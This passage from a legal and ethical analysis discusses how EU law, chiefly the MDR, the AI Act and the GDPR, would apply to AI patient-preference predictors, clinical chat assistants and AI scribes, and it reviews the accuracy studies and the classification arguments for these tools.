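2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which choices.
3. A doctor enters an incapacitated patient's characteristics, diagnosis and treatment options.
4. The program returns the probability that the patient would want each treatment.

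Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a highly educated Native American man of 70 with severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics in his condition, that is strong evidence that he would too. They lacked the data to build a model that makes predictions from similar people, so they tested one rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicted that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and it used no other information about the patient. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and human representatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the available scenarios were easier than average.

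*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design based on the patient's own words. A developer would further train an existing large language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts, health records and questionnaire answers. A doctor or relative could then describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would want.

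The model's output could also include reasons. In one example that Earp and colleagues quote, it cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. A family could check that email and judge how much weight it deserves. This check is essential because a language model's output can contain false evidence. A model with little material about a patient may also reproduce the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that developers can address in training.

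Agents built on language models can avoid the extra training. The developer gives a general model a record of the person's answers, which the model uses to respond as that person might. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind, ACPAgent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users state their preferences and work through medical scenarios with it while they still have capacity.

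Other researchers have built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. Earp and colleagues report that these agents predicted survey answers at about 85% of the rate at which the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The agents' accuracy was therefore lower than 85%. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would have predicted only 68% correctly. The questions came from a general social survey, and few of its topics resemble a decision about a ventilator.

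### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The largest test so far comes from Switzerland. Starke, Schopp, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used answers from 1,811 participants in a survey of older Europeans. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data a hospital would probably have on record, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. Each model predicted whether a participant would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

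That is a small gain over the 68% that human representatives achieve in the pooled studies, although the comparison with partners in the same sample is more informative. The result also covers only one survey question, answered by people healthy enough to take part. If 65% of them wanted resuscitation, for instance, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time.

Sim and colleagues reported a higher figure from a much smaller test. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained ACPAgent and compared its decisions with their own in five scenarios about resuscitation, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with it 86.7% of the time, equivalent to 65 of 75 decisions. But the participants had only just told the agent what they valued. A hospital would need to know whether it could still predict their choices years later,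 in an illness they had never discussed.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested how well GPT-4, a general-purpose model, could predict a person's choices between hypothetical treatments from a few of their other choices. Its average accuracy was 70.5% in the main experiment. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% after five sample questions to 64% after ten and then levelled off, so longer questionnaires may bring little benefit.

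A language model can also acknowledge a patient's values without giving them much weight. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two case descriptions and asked four models for recommendations. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 recommended more aggressive treatment than Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment was small and newer models have replaced these three, but it points to a risk that the choice of underlying model could influence whether a decision surrogate predicts that a patient wants to live.

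None of these researchers tested predictions for patients who had lost capacity. Such a test may never be fully possible, because a patient who dies cannot confirm the prediction and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest questioning people who are close to losing capacity and, where possible, again after they recover.

No hospital was using a decision surrogate in routine care when Ahmad surveyed the field in October 2025, and later reports describe only preparations. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that Ahmad is preparing a pilot, still at the conceptual stage, at an American medical facility. In Singapore, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype that its developers are extending as a proof of concept. The University of Zurich reports that significant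 ethical and practical problems must be resolved before hospitals could use such systems routinely.

### The case for a medical device

Article 2 of the MDR lists treatment of disease as a medical purpose, and the doctors ask what the woman would want only because they have to decide how to treat her. In *Snitem* (2017), a case on the older device directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a medical device without acting on the body. The program in that case used patients' data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. A decision surrogate also processes data about one patient to help doctors choose a treatment.

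A bolder argument is that the software serves another purpose in Article 2, compensation for a disability, because it partly makes up for the woman's lost ability to decide. However, it gives information to other people and does not restore any of that ability to her.

If a decision surrogate is a device, Rule 11 would probably place it in class III, because a decision based on its estimate may lead to death. A maker might argue that it belongs in class IIb because a person reviews every estimate. But the link to death is more direct than for software that reads mammograms, because a missed tumour may be found later, whereas a patient whom doctors do not resuscitate dies within minutes.

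A class III decision surrogate would need a notified body's certificate and, normally, a clinical investigation. From 2 August 2028 it would also be a high-risk AI system by the product route. Its maker would then have the same duties as the maker of a sepsis alarm, but would find it harder to declare the software's accuracy. Researchers can compare sepsis alerts with later diagnoses, whereas no later event reveals what an unconscious patient would have chosen. The maker could declare only how well the software predicts the answers of people who can still give them.

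Even then, the woman's family would lack the protections that apply only to listed uses, such as notice and an explanation of the decision. If a hospital built the software for its own patients, the MDR's exception for in-house devices could keep it out of the product route. This exception could matter a good deal because universities and hospitals are doing much of the early work.

### The case against

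The argument against classing a decision surrogate as a medical device is that it predicts a preference rather than a disease. The program in *Snitem* checked for medical dangers, such as harmful drug combinations. A decision surrogate could work perfectly without detecting any fact about the woman's health. Rule 11 does not settle whether the surrogate is a device, because it only assigns a class to software that is already one.

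Many things inform treatment decisions without being medical devices. A doctor may use a translation app to ask a patient whether she wants surgery, and her answer may determine whether she lives, but this use does not make the app a medical device. The same is true of the printed form on which someone writes an advance directive.

This argument is the stronger one for software that estimates only a preference, but it weakens once the product does more. If the software also calculates the woman's chance of recovery, it is predicting the course of a disease, which is a device function. A product that recommends a treatment is closer to the borderline. NUS Medicine calls its system a "patient co-pilot" that learns what matters to a person and suggests treatment choices to match. A European maker that used those words in its sales material would find it harder to deny a medical purpose than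 one that promised only a summary of the patient's values.

If the software is not a medical device, the device rules do not require it to have a CE mark, a notified body's review or clinical evidence, and only Annex III could make it high-risk.

### Annex III and the gap it leaves

Point 5(a), which covers public authorities' decisions about access to services such as healthcare, looks like the closest match. On an ordinary reading it does not apply, because the software estimates whether a patient would consent to treatment, not whether she is eligible for it. A public hospital that withheld resuscitation because of the software's estimate would be withholding care, but it would do so because it believed the woman would refuse, and a patient who refuses treatment remains eligible for it.

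The answer would change if the hospital used the estimates to allocate scarce beds. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, software that identifies people for preventive care stays off the high-risk list only if nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude patients. By the same reasoning, a predictor meant to help managers choose who gets an intensive care bed would fall under point 5(a), at least in a public hospital. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients, some of whom worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

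Point 5(d) covers emergency triage. A decision surrogate might well be used in an emergency department, but it would not classify calls or decide whom doctors should see first. It would become part of a triage system only if its estimate affected a patient's place in the queue.

Point 8(a) of Annex III, which covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts, could also apply. In some countries, a court settles disagreements between a doctor and a patient's representative about life-sustaining treatment. Software intended to help that court establish what the patient would have wanted could be high-risk, while the same software intended for a hospital might not be.

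A decision surrogate whose use is not listed can profile a patient in intimate detail and still not be high-risk under the AI Act. It meets the GDPR's definition of profiling, which expressly includes evaluating a person's preferences. But profiling only prevents a provider from using the exemptions in Article 6(3), and those exemptions matter only for listed uses.

A decision surrogate may therefore not be high-risk, although software that sorts patients in a waiting room is. If the surrogate were a chatbot, the AI Act would still require its provider to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and the hospital would still have to support AI literacy among its staff. A population-based version that only looked up a survey percentage might not count as an AI system. The Commission can add uses to Annex III under Article 7, but only within the annex's eight areas. The closest area is access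 to essential services, but a decision surrogate would fit it poorly unless the Commission treated a wrongly assumed refusal as a denial of care.

### The law that would still apply

Data protection law would impose the most immediate limits. The woman's health records are special-category data under the GDPR, and so is anything in her emails that reveals her religion or political opinions. The simplest legal basis is explicit consent that she gave before the stroke. Earp and colleagues also prefer this, but if a patient gave no such consent, they suggest getting it from a representative or using the patient's public posts. Both alternatives are legally uncertain in the EU. Whether a relative may consent for an incapacitated adult depends on national law, because the GDPR has no general rule allowing it. Posts that a person has clearly made public are exempt from the restrictions on special-category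 data, but using them still requires a legal basis.

A hospital may process health records to provide care, but that legal ground is much weaker for searching a patient's private emails. The emails also contain information about the people who wrote to the patient. Running the model on the hospital's own computers, as Earp and colleagues propose, would reduce the risk of leaks but would not provide a legal basis for the search.

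The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine, binds the states that have ratified it, which include France and Spain but not Germany. Under Article 6, doctors may treat an adult who cannot consent only with the authorisation of a representative, or of an authority, person or body that the law provides for, and software is none of these. Article 8 allows necessary treatment in an emergency without that authorisation. Article 9 requires doctors to take account of wishes the patient has previously expressed. An email in which the patient refused life support could count as such a wish, but a model's estimate could not, because the patient never expressed it.

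The convention is less helpful when doctors propose to withhold treatment. Article 6 sets conditions for carrying out an intervention, but a do-not-resuscitate order is an instruction not to intervene. National law therefore has to determine who may make that order and on what evidence.

German law requires the representative to establish a patient's presumed will from concrete indications, such as earlier statements, religious or ethical beliefs and other personal values. Under that test, a finding that 80% of similar women would refuse resuscitation is weak evidence of what this woman would want. Her own email would be much better evidence, and software that found it would be useful even if nobody relied on the probability it calculated. If the doctor and the representative disagree about a treatment on which the patient's life depends, the representative's decision needs court approval.

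Under French law, the doctor decides whether to limit life-sustaining treatment, after a collective procedure with colleagues. The doctor must look for advance directives and, if there are none, ask the person the patient designated to speak for them, or otherwise the family. An estimate of the patient's wishes shown to a French doctor would therefore reach the person who decides, who in Germany is the patient's representative.

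Families may also have a claim for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether or not it is a medical device, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A family would still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody can prove what the patient wanted.

### One estimate, three uses

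Suppose the software gives an 80% probability that the woman would refuse resuscitation. The following cases use the same model and data and differ only in the maker's intended purpose.

In the family version, the maker sells the software to help relatives reflect on what the patient valued. It shows them the estimate with passages from the patient's letters. The software informs a conversation and makes no recommendation to a clinician, so the case for calling it a medical device is weak, and it is probably not high-risk. A daughter who uses it at home is not a deployer under the AI Act, because her use is personal.

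In the doctor's version, the maker sells the software as support for treatment decisions, which strengthens the case for a class III device and high-risk status. The doctor enters the diagnosis and prognosis, and the software shows whether the patient would probably want resuscitation. The preference argument is still available, so the classification is uncertain until the Commission or a court decides. If the doctor merely confirms the software's answer, the estimate itself might count as an automated decision under the GDPR, as the credit score did in *SCHUFA*.

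In the automatic version, the software writes a do-not-resuscitate order into the patient's record whenever the probability exceeds a set level. Because the software then determines treatment directly, its maker could hardly deny that it has a medical purpose. Article 22 of the GDPR would normally prohibit such a decision. Because the decision relies on health data, it would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

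| Use of the estimate | Medical device? | High-risk under the AI Act? | Main limit in other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the family | Probably not | Probably not | Legal basis for using private data |
| Shown to the doctor | Arguable; class III if so | Yes, if it is a device that needs a notified body | National rules on who decides and on what evidence |
| Turned into an order | Probably, in class III | Yes, if a notified body must assess it | GDPR limits on automated decisions |

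A hospital could depart from the maker's label by buying the family version and showing its output to doctors, or by letting a clerk copy the output into the patient's record. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The hospital could therefore become responsible for a product it did not design. This applies only if the new use meets the conditions of Article 6, which again raises the question of whether the software is a medical device.

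*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes two imagined programs that use the same kind of model for different purposes. CareDecider predicts what a comatose patient would want and gives the prediction to her doctor. PrefList uses the model only to choose which questions to ask people who are planning their care, and doctors see the answers but no prediction. PrefList would be much harder to classify as a medical device, although a biased model could still lead it to ask some patients the wrong questions.

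### The objection from autonomy

Critics of the population-based design object that it treats the woman as a member of a group. Her age and religion may correlate with refusing treatment, but they are not her reasons for refusing it. The personalised design partly answers this objection by using her own words. Funer and Hempeler argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* that the problem remains, because even a highly accurate prediction is not a decision she made. In their view, the legitimacy of the treatment depends on her own considered will.

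Earp and colleagues reply that critics should compare the software with what happens now. Relatives also guess, often wrongly, and some patients have no relatives to ask. Six of the 15 participants in the Singapore workshops could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. For such patients, the alternative to a prediction may be a stranger's view of their best interests.

This reply justifies using the software as evidence, but it does not show that acting on a correct prediction respects autonomy. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, doubts that anyone can still respect the autonomy of a person who has lost the capacity to decide, and offers other reasons for using the technology. The software may honour the patient's identity and relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding. These more modest aims would not give a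 prediction authority over a family that disagreed with it.

There is also a dispute about what the software should predict. Suppose the woman would have refused an infusion solely because she was terrified of needles. If the software's task were to predict her actual choice, the correct prediction would be a refusal. Earp and colleagues would not count that refusal, because they want the software to identify the treatment that fits her deeper values. This aim is reasonable, but it undermines the published accuracy figures, which measure agreement with the choices people say they would make. A program that corrects for fear or weakness of will would sometimes contradict those choices by design, so researchers would need another way to tell a correction from a mistake.

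Relatives may find it hard to go against a numerical prediction. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the possibility that families and doctors would be morally, or even legally, obliged to follow an accurate predictor. Earp and colleagues would make its use optional and keep people responsible for the decision. The relatives interviewed in the American study seem to want the same. Of the 26, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but a recurring view was that relatives should decide how to use them. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

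### Fairness between groups

A population-based predictor is most accurate for people with common views. If, for example, 70% of an ethnic majority and 30% of an ethnic minority would refuse resuscitation in a given condition, software that predicted refusal for everyone would be right for 70% of the majority but only 30% of the minority. Adding ethnicity to the model would improve its average accuracy, but it would also make a patient's ethnicity a reason to treat her differently.

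Ahmad explains why standard fairness tests do not resolve this. Black patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of a history of mistrust. Forcing the software to recommend these orders equally often for both groups would override real differences in what people want. Training it on existing orders without correction could preserve the effects of past discrimination. Ahmad expects models based on an individual patient's data to do better. But these models may create inequality too, because people who write little provide less data for training.

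Some errors are also more serious than others. If the software wrongly predicts that the woman wants treatment, her family and doctors can stop treatment later, but if it wrongly predicts refusal, she dies. Ahmad therefore proposes training models with a heavier penalty for wrongly predicting refusal.

Such a penalty sets a threshold for withholding resuscitation. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse resuscitation, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is *k* times as bad as wrongly attempting it. Withholding is the better choice only if *p* > *k*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1). The estimate of 80% for the stroke patient would justify a do-not-resuscitate order if *k* is 3, which gives a threshold of 75%, but not if *k* is 9, which gives 90%. The calculation assumes that the probabilities are reliable for patients like her. No dataset can supply the value of *k*, so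 whoever sets it makes a moral judgment on behalf of every patient. The AI Act would require the provider to document that choice only if the software were high-risk.

### Whether prediction would displace advance care planning

People can avoid much of this uncertainty through advance care planning, in which they state their wishes while they still have capacity, including in conversations with family and clinicians and in written directives. Funer and Hempeler fear that prediction would replace this planning, and would accept software at most as a secondary aid when there is no other guidance. A critic quoted by Earp and colleagues calls advance directives a "simple hammer" that would do the job more efficiently.

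Earp and colleagues answer that health services have promoted directives for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes patients more likely to receive the care they want. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025), however, cites studies that link planning to better quality of life and less unwanted treatment. Even if directives have a weak record, that does not show that predictions would do better. Nobody has compared the two in patients who later lost capacity.

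AI can also help people plan their own care. Hsu and colleagues built a website with three AI assistants that interview users about their values, answer medical questions and review the consequences of each choice. In a comparison with 12 participants, the assistants improved users' knowledge and confidence in their decisions, and 92% preferred the version with the assistants. The study was too small and too short to show whether the participants' directives would later guide their care.

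A personalised predictor could fill in a draft directive for its user to correct and sign. Earp and colleagues credit this idea to two of their commentators. The woman could have rejected a wrong prediction herself, years before the stroke. Her signature would also have changed the prediction's legal standing, because doctors would then have had a wish she had expressed.

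## Chat assistants and note-taking software in the clinic

Some of the experimental decision surrogates run on general-purpose language models that anyone can use in a browser. Doctors use the same models for ordinary clinical work. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and blood results and ask for the most likely diagnoses. A company that sold software for that task would need a CE mark and a notified body's certificate. The maker of a general chat assistant usually has neither, and may still be acting legally.

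### Why a chat assistant can diagnose without being a medical device

A product that can diagnose is not necessarily a medical device, because device status depends on the manufacturer's purpose. In *Brain Products* (2012), a competitor sued to stop BioSemi from selling equipment that recorded brain activity, because it had no CE mark as a medical device. BioSemi had declared that the equipment was not for medical use. The EU's Court of Justice held that, under the older device directive, equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

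MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) applies the same idea to software. This is the June 2025 revision of MDCG 2019-11, which is not binding. It takes manufacturers through five questions:

1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it drive one? If so, the device rules already cover it.
3. Does it do more with data than store, transmit, compress or simply search them?
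4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own?

A general chat assistant is software that does far more than store data. Whether it is used for the benefit of an individual patient depends on what the user asks. The standard treatment of pneumonia, for example, is generic information, which the guidance leaves outside the device rules along with scientific literature and medical atlases. If a doctor pastes in one patient's results to get advice about that patient, the assistant is still not a device as long as its maker has given it no medical purpose.

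Under the guidance, the risk of harm to patients affects only which class a device is assigned under Rule 11, not whether software counts as a device. An assistant that gave millions of people bad advice about chest pain could therefore fall outside the device rules, while a small app that calculates one drug's dose for a particular patient falls inside them.

### How far a disclaimer goes

Makers of general assistants commonly state in their terms of use that the product is not for diagnosis. Under the MDR, that statement must be read together with the instructions and sales material. MDCG expects the stated purpose to cover every medical function unambiguously.

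A disclaimer of medical use works when it is consistent with everything else the company publishes. If a company advertises its assistant for drafting letters and writing code, a doctor who uses it to investigate abdominal pain has chosen that use. The disclaimer fails if the company's website shows a doctor uploading a scan and receiving a list of diagnoses. That advertisement would also be a medical claim, which a manufacturer may not make without clinical evidence.

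Design is harder to judge, because the MDR defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states, not how the product works. A manufacturer could build an assistant that connects to patients' records, asks for symptoms and current medicines, and ranks the possible illnesses, yet still call it an information tool. The guidance makes that label hard to defend, because it counts tools as medical devices if they combine medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. On-screen text that asks a doctor to enter symptoms is also arguably an instruction for use, and therefore part of what the manufacturer states.

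MDCG's original guidance (2019) exempted "simple search", such as finding a record by its label. The 2025 revision keeps that exemption but excludes natural-language search that contributes to a medical purpose. A maker can no longer assume that an assistant is outside the rules because it only finds information in a patient's file.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and left the European Economic Area out of the initial launch. Users can connect their medical records and ask about their test results, which brings the product close to being a medical device under EU law. OpenAI states that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but in the EU that statement alone would be a weak defence for a feature that interprets a person's results in light of their own records.

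The AI Act defines intended purpose in almost the same way, but the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are stricter when a provider does not address high-risk uses. A system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude such uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) regards this approach as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may set a high bar.

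The presumption probably matters less for diagnosis than it seems to, because the product route depends on the assistant's status under the MDR. The MDR requires the manufacturer to intend a medical purpose, and guidelines on the AI Act cannot substitute for that intention.

Uses listed in Annex III have no such hurdle. If a provider markets its assistant for every task in a hospital and doesn't exclude ranking emergency patients, the assistant could be high-risk under point 5(d). Osborne Clarke suggests that a chatbot that assesses the urgency of a mental health crisis and directs the response could also be in scope. The draft could thus make a general assistant high-risk because a nurse might use it to sort patients in a waiting room, even though its daily use for diagnosis would not make it high-risk.

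### One product in three versions

Suppose a company sells software that listens to a consultation through the doctor's phone.

The first version transcribes what the doctor and patient say. The guidance lists speech-to-text among communication systems, which are normally not medical devices, and treats word processing as a non-medical purpose. Transcription is not a listed use either, so this version is not high-risk. A transcription error can still cause harm, for instance if a patient says "I can't take penicillin" and the transcript has "I can take penicillin", but that risk does not make the software a medical device.

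The second version summarises the consultation and suggests a diagnosis code, such as the one for type 2 diabetes. If the code is used only to bill an insurer, its purpose is not medical. That changes if the summary and code go into the record that the next doctor will rely on. The software then selects which complaints to keep, and the guidance covers software that creates or modifies medical information for a medical purpose. In a similar example from the guidance, a voice recorder is not a medical device, but an extension that detects dementia from the recordings is.

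If the second version is a device, class I is hard to defend, because MDCG considers Rule 11's wording for class IIa generally applicable to all medical device software. The company can reasonably argue that its product is not a device, or it can accept class IIa or higher.

The third version recommends a treatment, including the drug and dose. It supports decisions about an individual patient, so it is a medical device in class IIa or higher. Software that suggests creams for mild eczema might stay in class IIa, while software that sets chemotherapy doses would probably be in class III, because a wrong dose could be fatal.

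| What the software does | Medical device? | MDR class | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | No | None | No |
| Summarises it and suggests a diagnosis code for the patient's record | Probably | IIa | Yes, if it is a device |
| Recommends treatment | Yes | IIa, IIb or III | Yes |

The GDPR applies to all three versions, because each of them processes health data.

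The company could sell the three functions as separate modules and have a notified body certify only the medical ones. It would have to show users clearly which modules are certified. But if the treatment module works from the transcript, the company cannot leave transcription out of the assessment, because the guidance includes non-medical functions that a device depends on. An update can also turn an existing product into a medical device, so a hospital that buys plain transcription software should check what each new release adds.

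### Sweden's inspection of an AI scribe

Companies sell products like the second version as "AI scribes". The Swedish company Tandem Health (2025) stated on its website that its scribe was class I software and so not high-risk under the AI Act. In early 2026, Sweden's Medical Products Agency began inspecting scribes used in Swedish healthcare, including Tandem's. The agency preliminarily concluded that class I is not enough, according to Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026), a summary the company published with the agency's permission. The agency planned to issue its final report later in 2026.

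This account comes from the inspected company, which now has a commercial interest in a strict reading of the rules. Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* announces that the scribe received a class IIa certificate after a notified body's review. The company's coding assistant, which suggests diagnosis and procedure codes after a consultation, had received a class IIa certificate in February 2026. If the scribe was the first in Europe to reach class IIa, the scribes hospitals used before then had no certificate in that class. The certificate also puts the scribe in the AI Act's high-risk category, which the company had said did not apply to it.

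Great Britain has its own device rules, and its medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published guidance in July on when such products count as medical devices. Clinicians have had difficulty checking a product's regulatory status themselves, and *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on scribes available to British clinicians, describes a lack of support for doing so. In the EU, one clue to a product's status is the notified body's four-digit number beside the CE mark. Ordinary class I software has the mark without a number because its maker assessed it without a notified body.

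### How much people use these tools, and how often they err

In an American Medical Association survey published in February 2025, 66% of physicians used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health or wellness. Neither figure measures how much of this use involves diagnosis, and the survey covered only American doctors.

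AI scribes seem to save clinicians effort. Tandem Health cites a narrative review in *Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Therapy* that found they consistently reduced the burden of documentation, but often left things out and occasionally invented statements that mattered clinically.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) reports how often language models invent or omit information in clinical notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that the models had written from consultations. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or care if nobody corrected them. If inventions occurred at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The researchers reduced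 serious errors by changing the models' instructions. Several of them worked for TORTUS, which makes an AI scribe.

Chat assistants can perform much worse in conversation with a user than when tested alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the British public. When three language models were given written medical scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the same scenarios with those models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Newer models have replaced these three, but a manufacturer that tests only the model could still miss such a gap. Clinical evidence under the MDR should reveal it, but the maker of an assistant with no medical purpose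 does not have to produce that evidence.

Results are better when software checks a clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied a tool built on an OpenAI model at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool reviewed clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who reviewed a sample of them found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who said they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI staff took part in the study. If the tool were sold in the EU to check clinicians' work, it would be a medical device.

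When an assistant's mistake harms a patient, it is often unclear who is liable. *European Commission Moves to Ease AI Rules* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports on a World Health Organization survey of 50 countries in its European region. Only four had liability standards for AI in healthcare, and 86% named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adopting it.

### When a hospital or developer becomes the provider

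The maker of a general assistant may not intend it for medical use, but a company or hospital can adapt it for that purpose. If that makes the system high-risk, the company or hospital takes on the provider's duties, as does a hospital that repurposes a decision surrogate. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the amended text, expressly includes general-purpose systems in this rule. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on one also takes on the provider's duties, though a contract can allocate them differently for rebranding.

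Suppose a software company takes a general assistant, instructs it to recommend treatments and sells it to clinics as a ward adviser. The adviser is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, so it is high-risk and the software company is its provider. The assistant's original maker no longer counts as the provider of that system.

A doctor who asks a chat assistant about one patient almost certainly does not become a provider, because asking a question does not change the maker's stated purpose. It is less clear whether a hospital becomes one if it instructs staff in a written protocol to consult the assistant on every difficult diagnosis. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should include examples.

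The original maker must cooperate closely with the new provider. The Omnibus spelled out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The maker may still protect its trade secrets, and it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A disclaimer can therefore protect the maker more here than in classification, where, under the draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of service cannot keep a product out of the high-risk category if the marketing contradicts it. Article 25 requires only a clear statement, so the company that adapts the product may get no help.

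That company may have a second claim. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to this paragraph, which has no exception for suppliers who have ruled out high-risk use. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A developer who releases a free and open-source general-purpose model online would therefore need a written agreement even with a clinic it does not know about. Article 25 does not specify how the clinic could obtain this agreement, or what happens if a supplier refuses.

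Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has separately required makers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Most open-source models are exempt.

The adapted product may also have a different supervisor. Under recital 31 of the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with exceptions where a sector has its own supervisors. National authorities supervise systems that another company has built on the model.

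### Software that a hospital builds for itself

A hospital can also download an open model, train it on its own past notes and run it on its own computers to suggest treatments. This software is a medical device, but Article 5(5) of the MDR frees a health institution from most of the regulation for devices that it makes and uses in-house. The software must still meet the MDR's basic safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must:

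- keep the device within its own legal entity;
- make and use it under a suitable quality management system;
- justify in its documentation why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance;
- publish a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the basic requirements, or explains where it does not;
- document its design, performance and intended purpose;
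- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.

The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale, and member states may restrict it further.

The condition about equivalent products becomes harder to meet as companies certify more such products. A hospital that builds its own scribe to save money would not meet it once a suitable certified scribe is on sale, but a hospital might if its patients speak a language that no certified scribe handles well. The rule on legal entities prevents a hospital from passing its tool to a separately owned hospital.

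Using a commercial model over the internet makes the exemption less certain. The hospital writes the instructions and builds the screen that doctors see, but another company runs the model and can change it. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it itself has a better argument that it made the device in-house.

Like a mammogram reader that a hospital builds for itself, the treatment adviser is not high-risk by the product route, so the hospital avoids the high-risk duties. But Article 25's provisions on the model maker's cooperation and a written agreement also apply only if the adapted system is high-risk. The hospital must therefore show that its device is safe without any right under Article 25 to learn how the model is known to fail. If the hospital used the software to rank emergency patients, Annex III would make the system high-risk. The hospital would then have that right, unless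 the maker had ruled out such uses and would not sign an agreement.

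## The proposal to regulate medical AI mainly through the device rules

Software that recommends treatment needs a notified body's certificate under the device rules, and from August 2028 its maker must also meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. Device makers call this double regulation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to end it by making the device rules the main law for medical AI and applying only a few articles of the AI Act to it. The Omnibus does not include this change, but the proposal is still before Parliament and the Council as part of a wider reform of the device rules.

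### Two bills and a compromise

The Commission presented the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates Key implications for MedTech*, it offered device makers later deadlines, wider use of real-world testing and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems before sale), and a clearer relationship between the AI Act and the device rules. It left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, where the Act's duties apply to them directly.

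The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as COM(2025) 1023, followed four weeks later, on 16 December. It would reform the device rules, and most of it concerns certificates, audits and clinical evidence. One short article would amend the AI Act to move both device regulations to Section B.

On 26 March 2026, Parliament adopted a position on the Omnibus that went further. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary for device makers, explains that Amendment 44 deleted Section A and moved every law in it to Section B. The change would have covered toys and lifts as well as medical devices.

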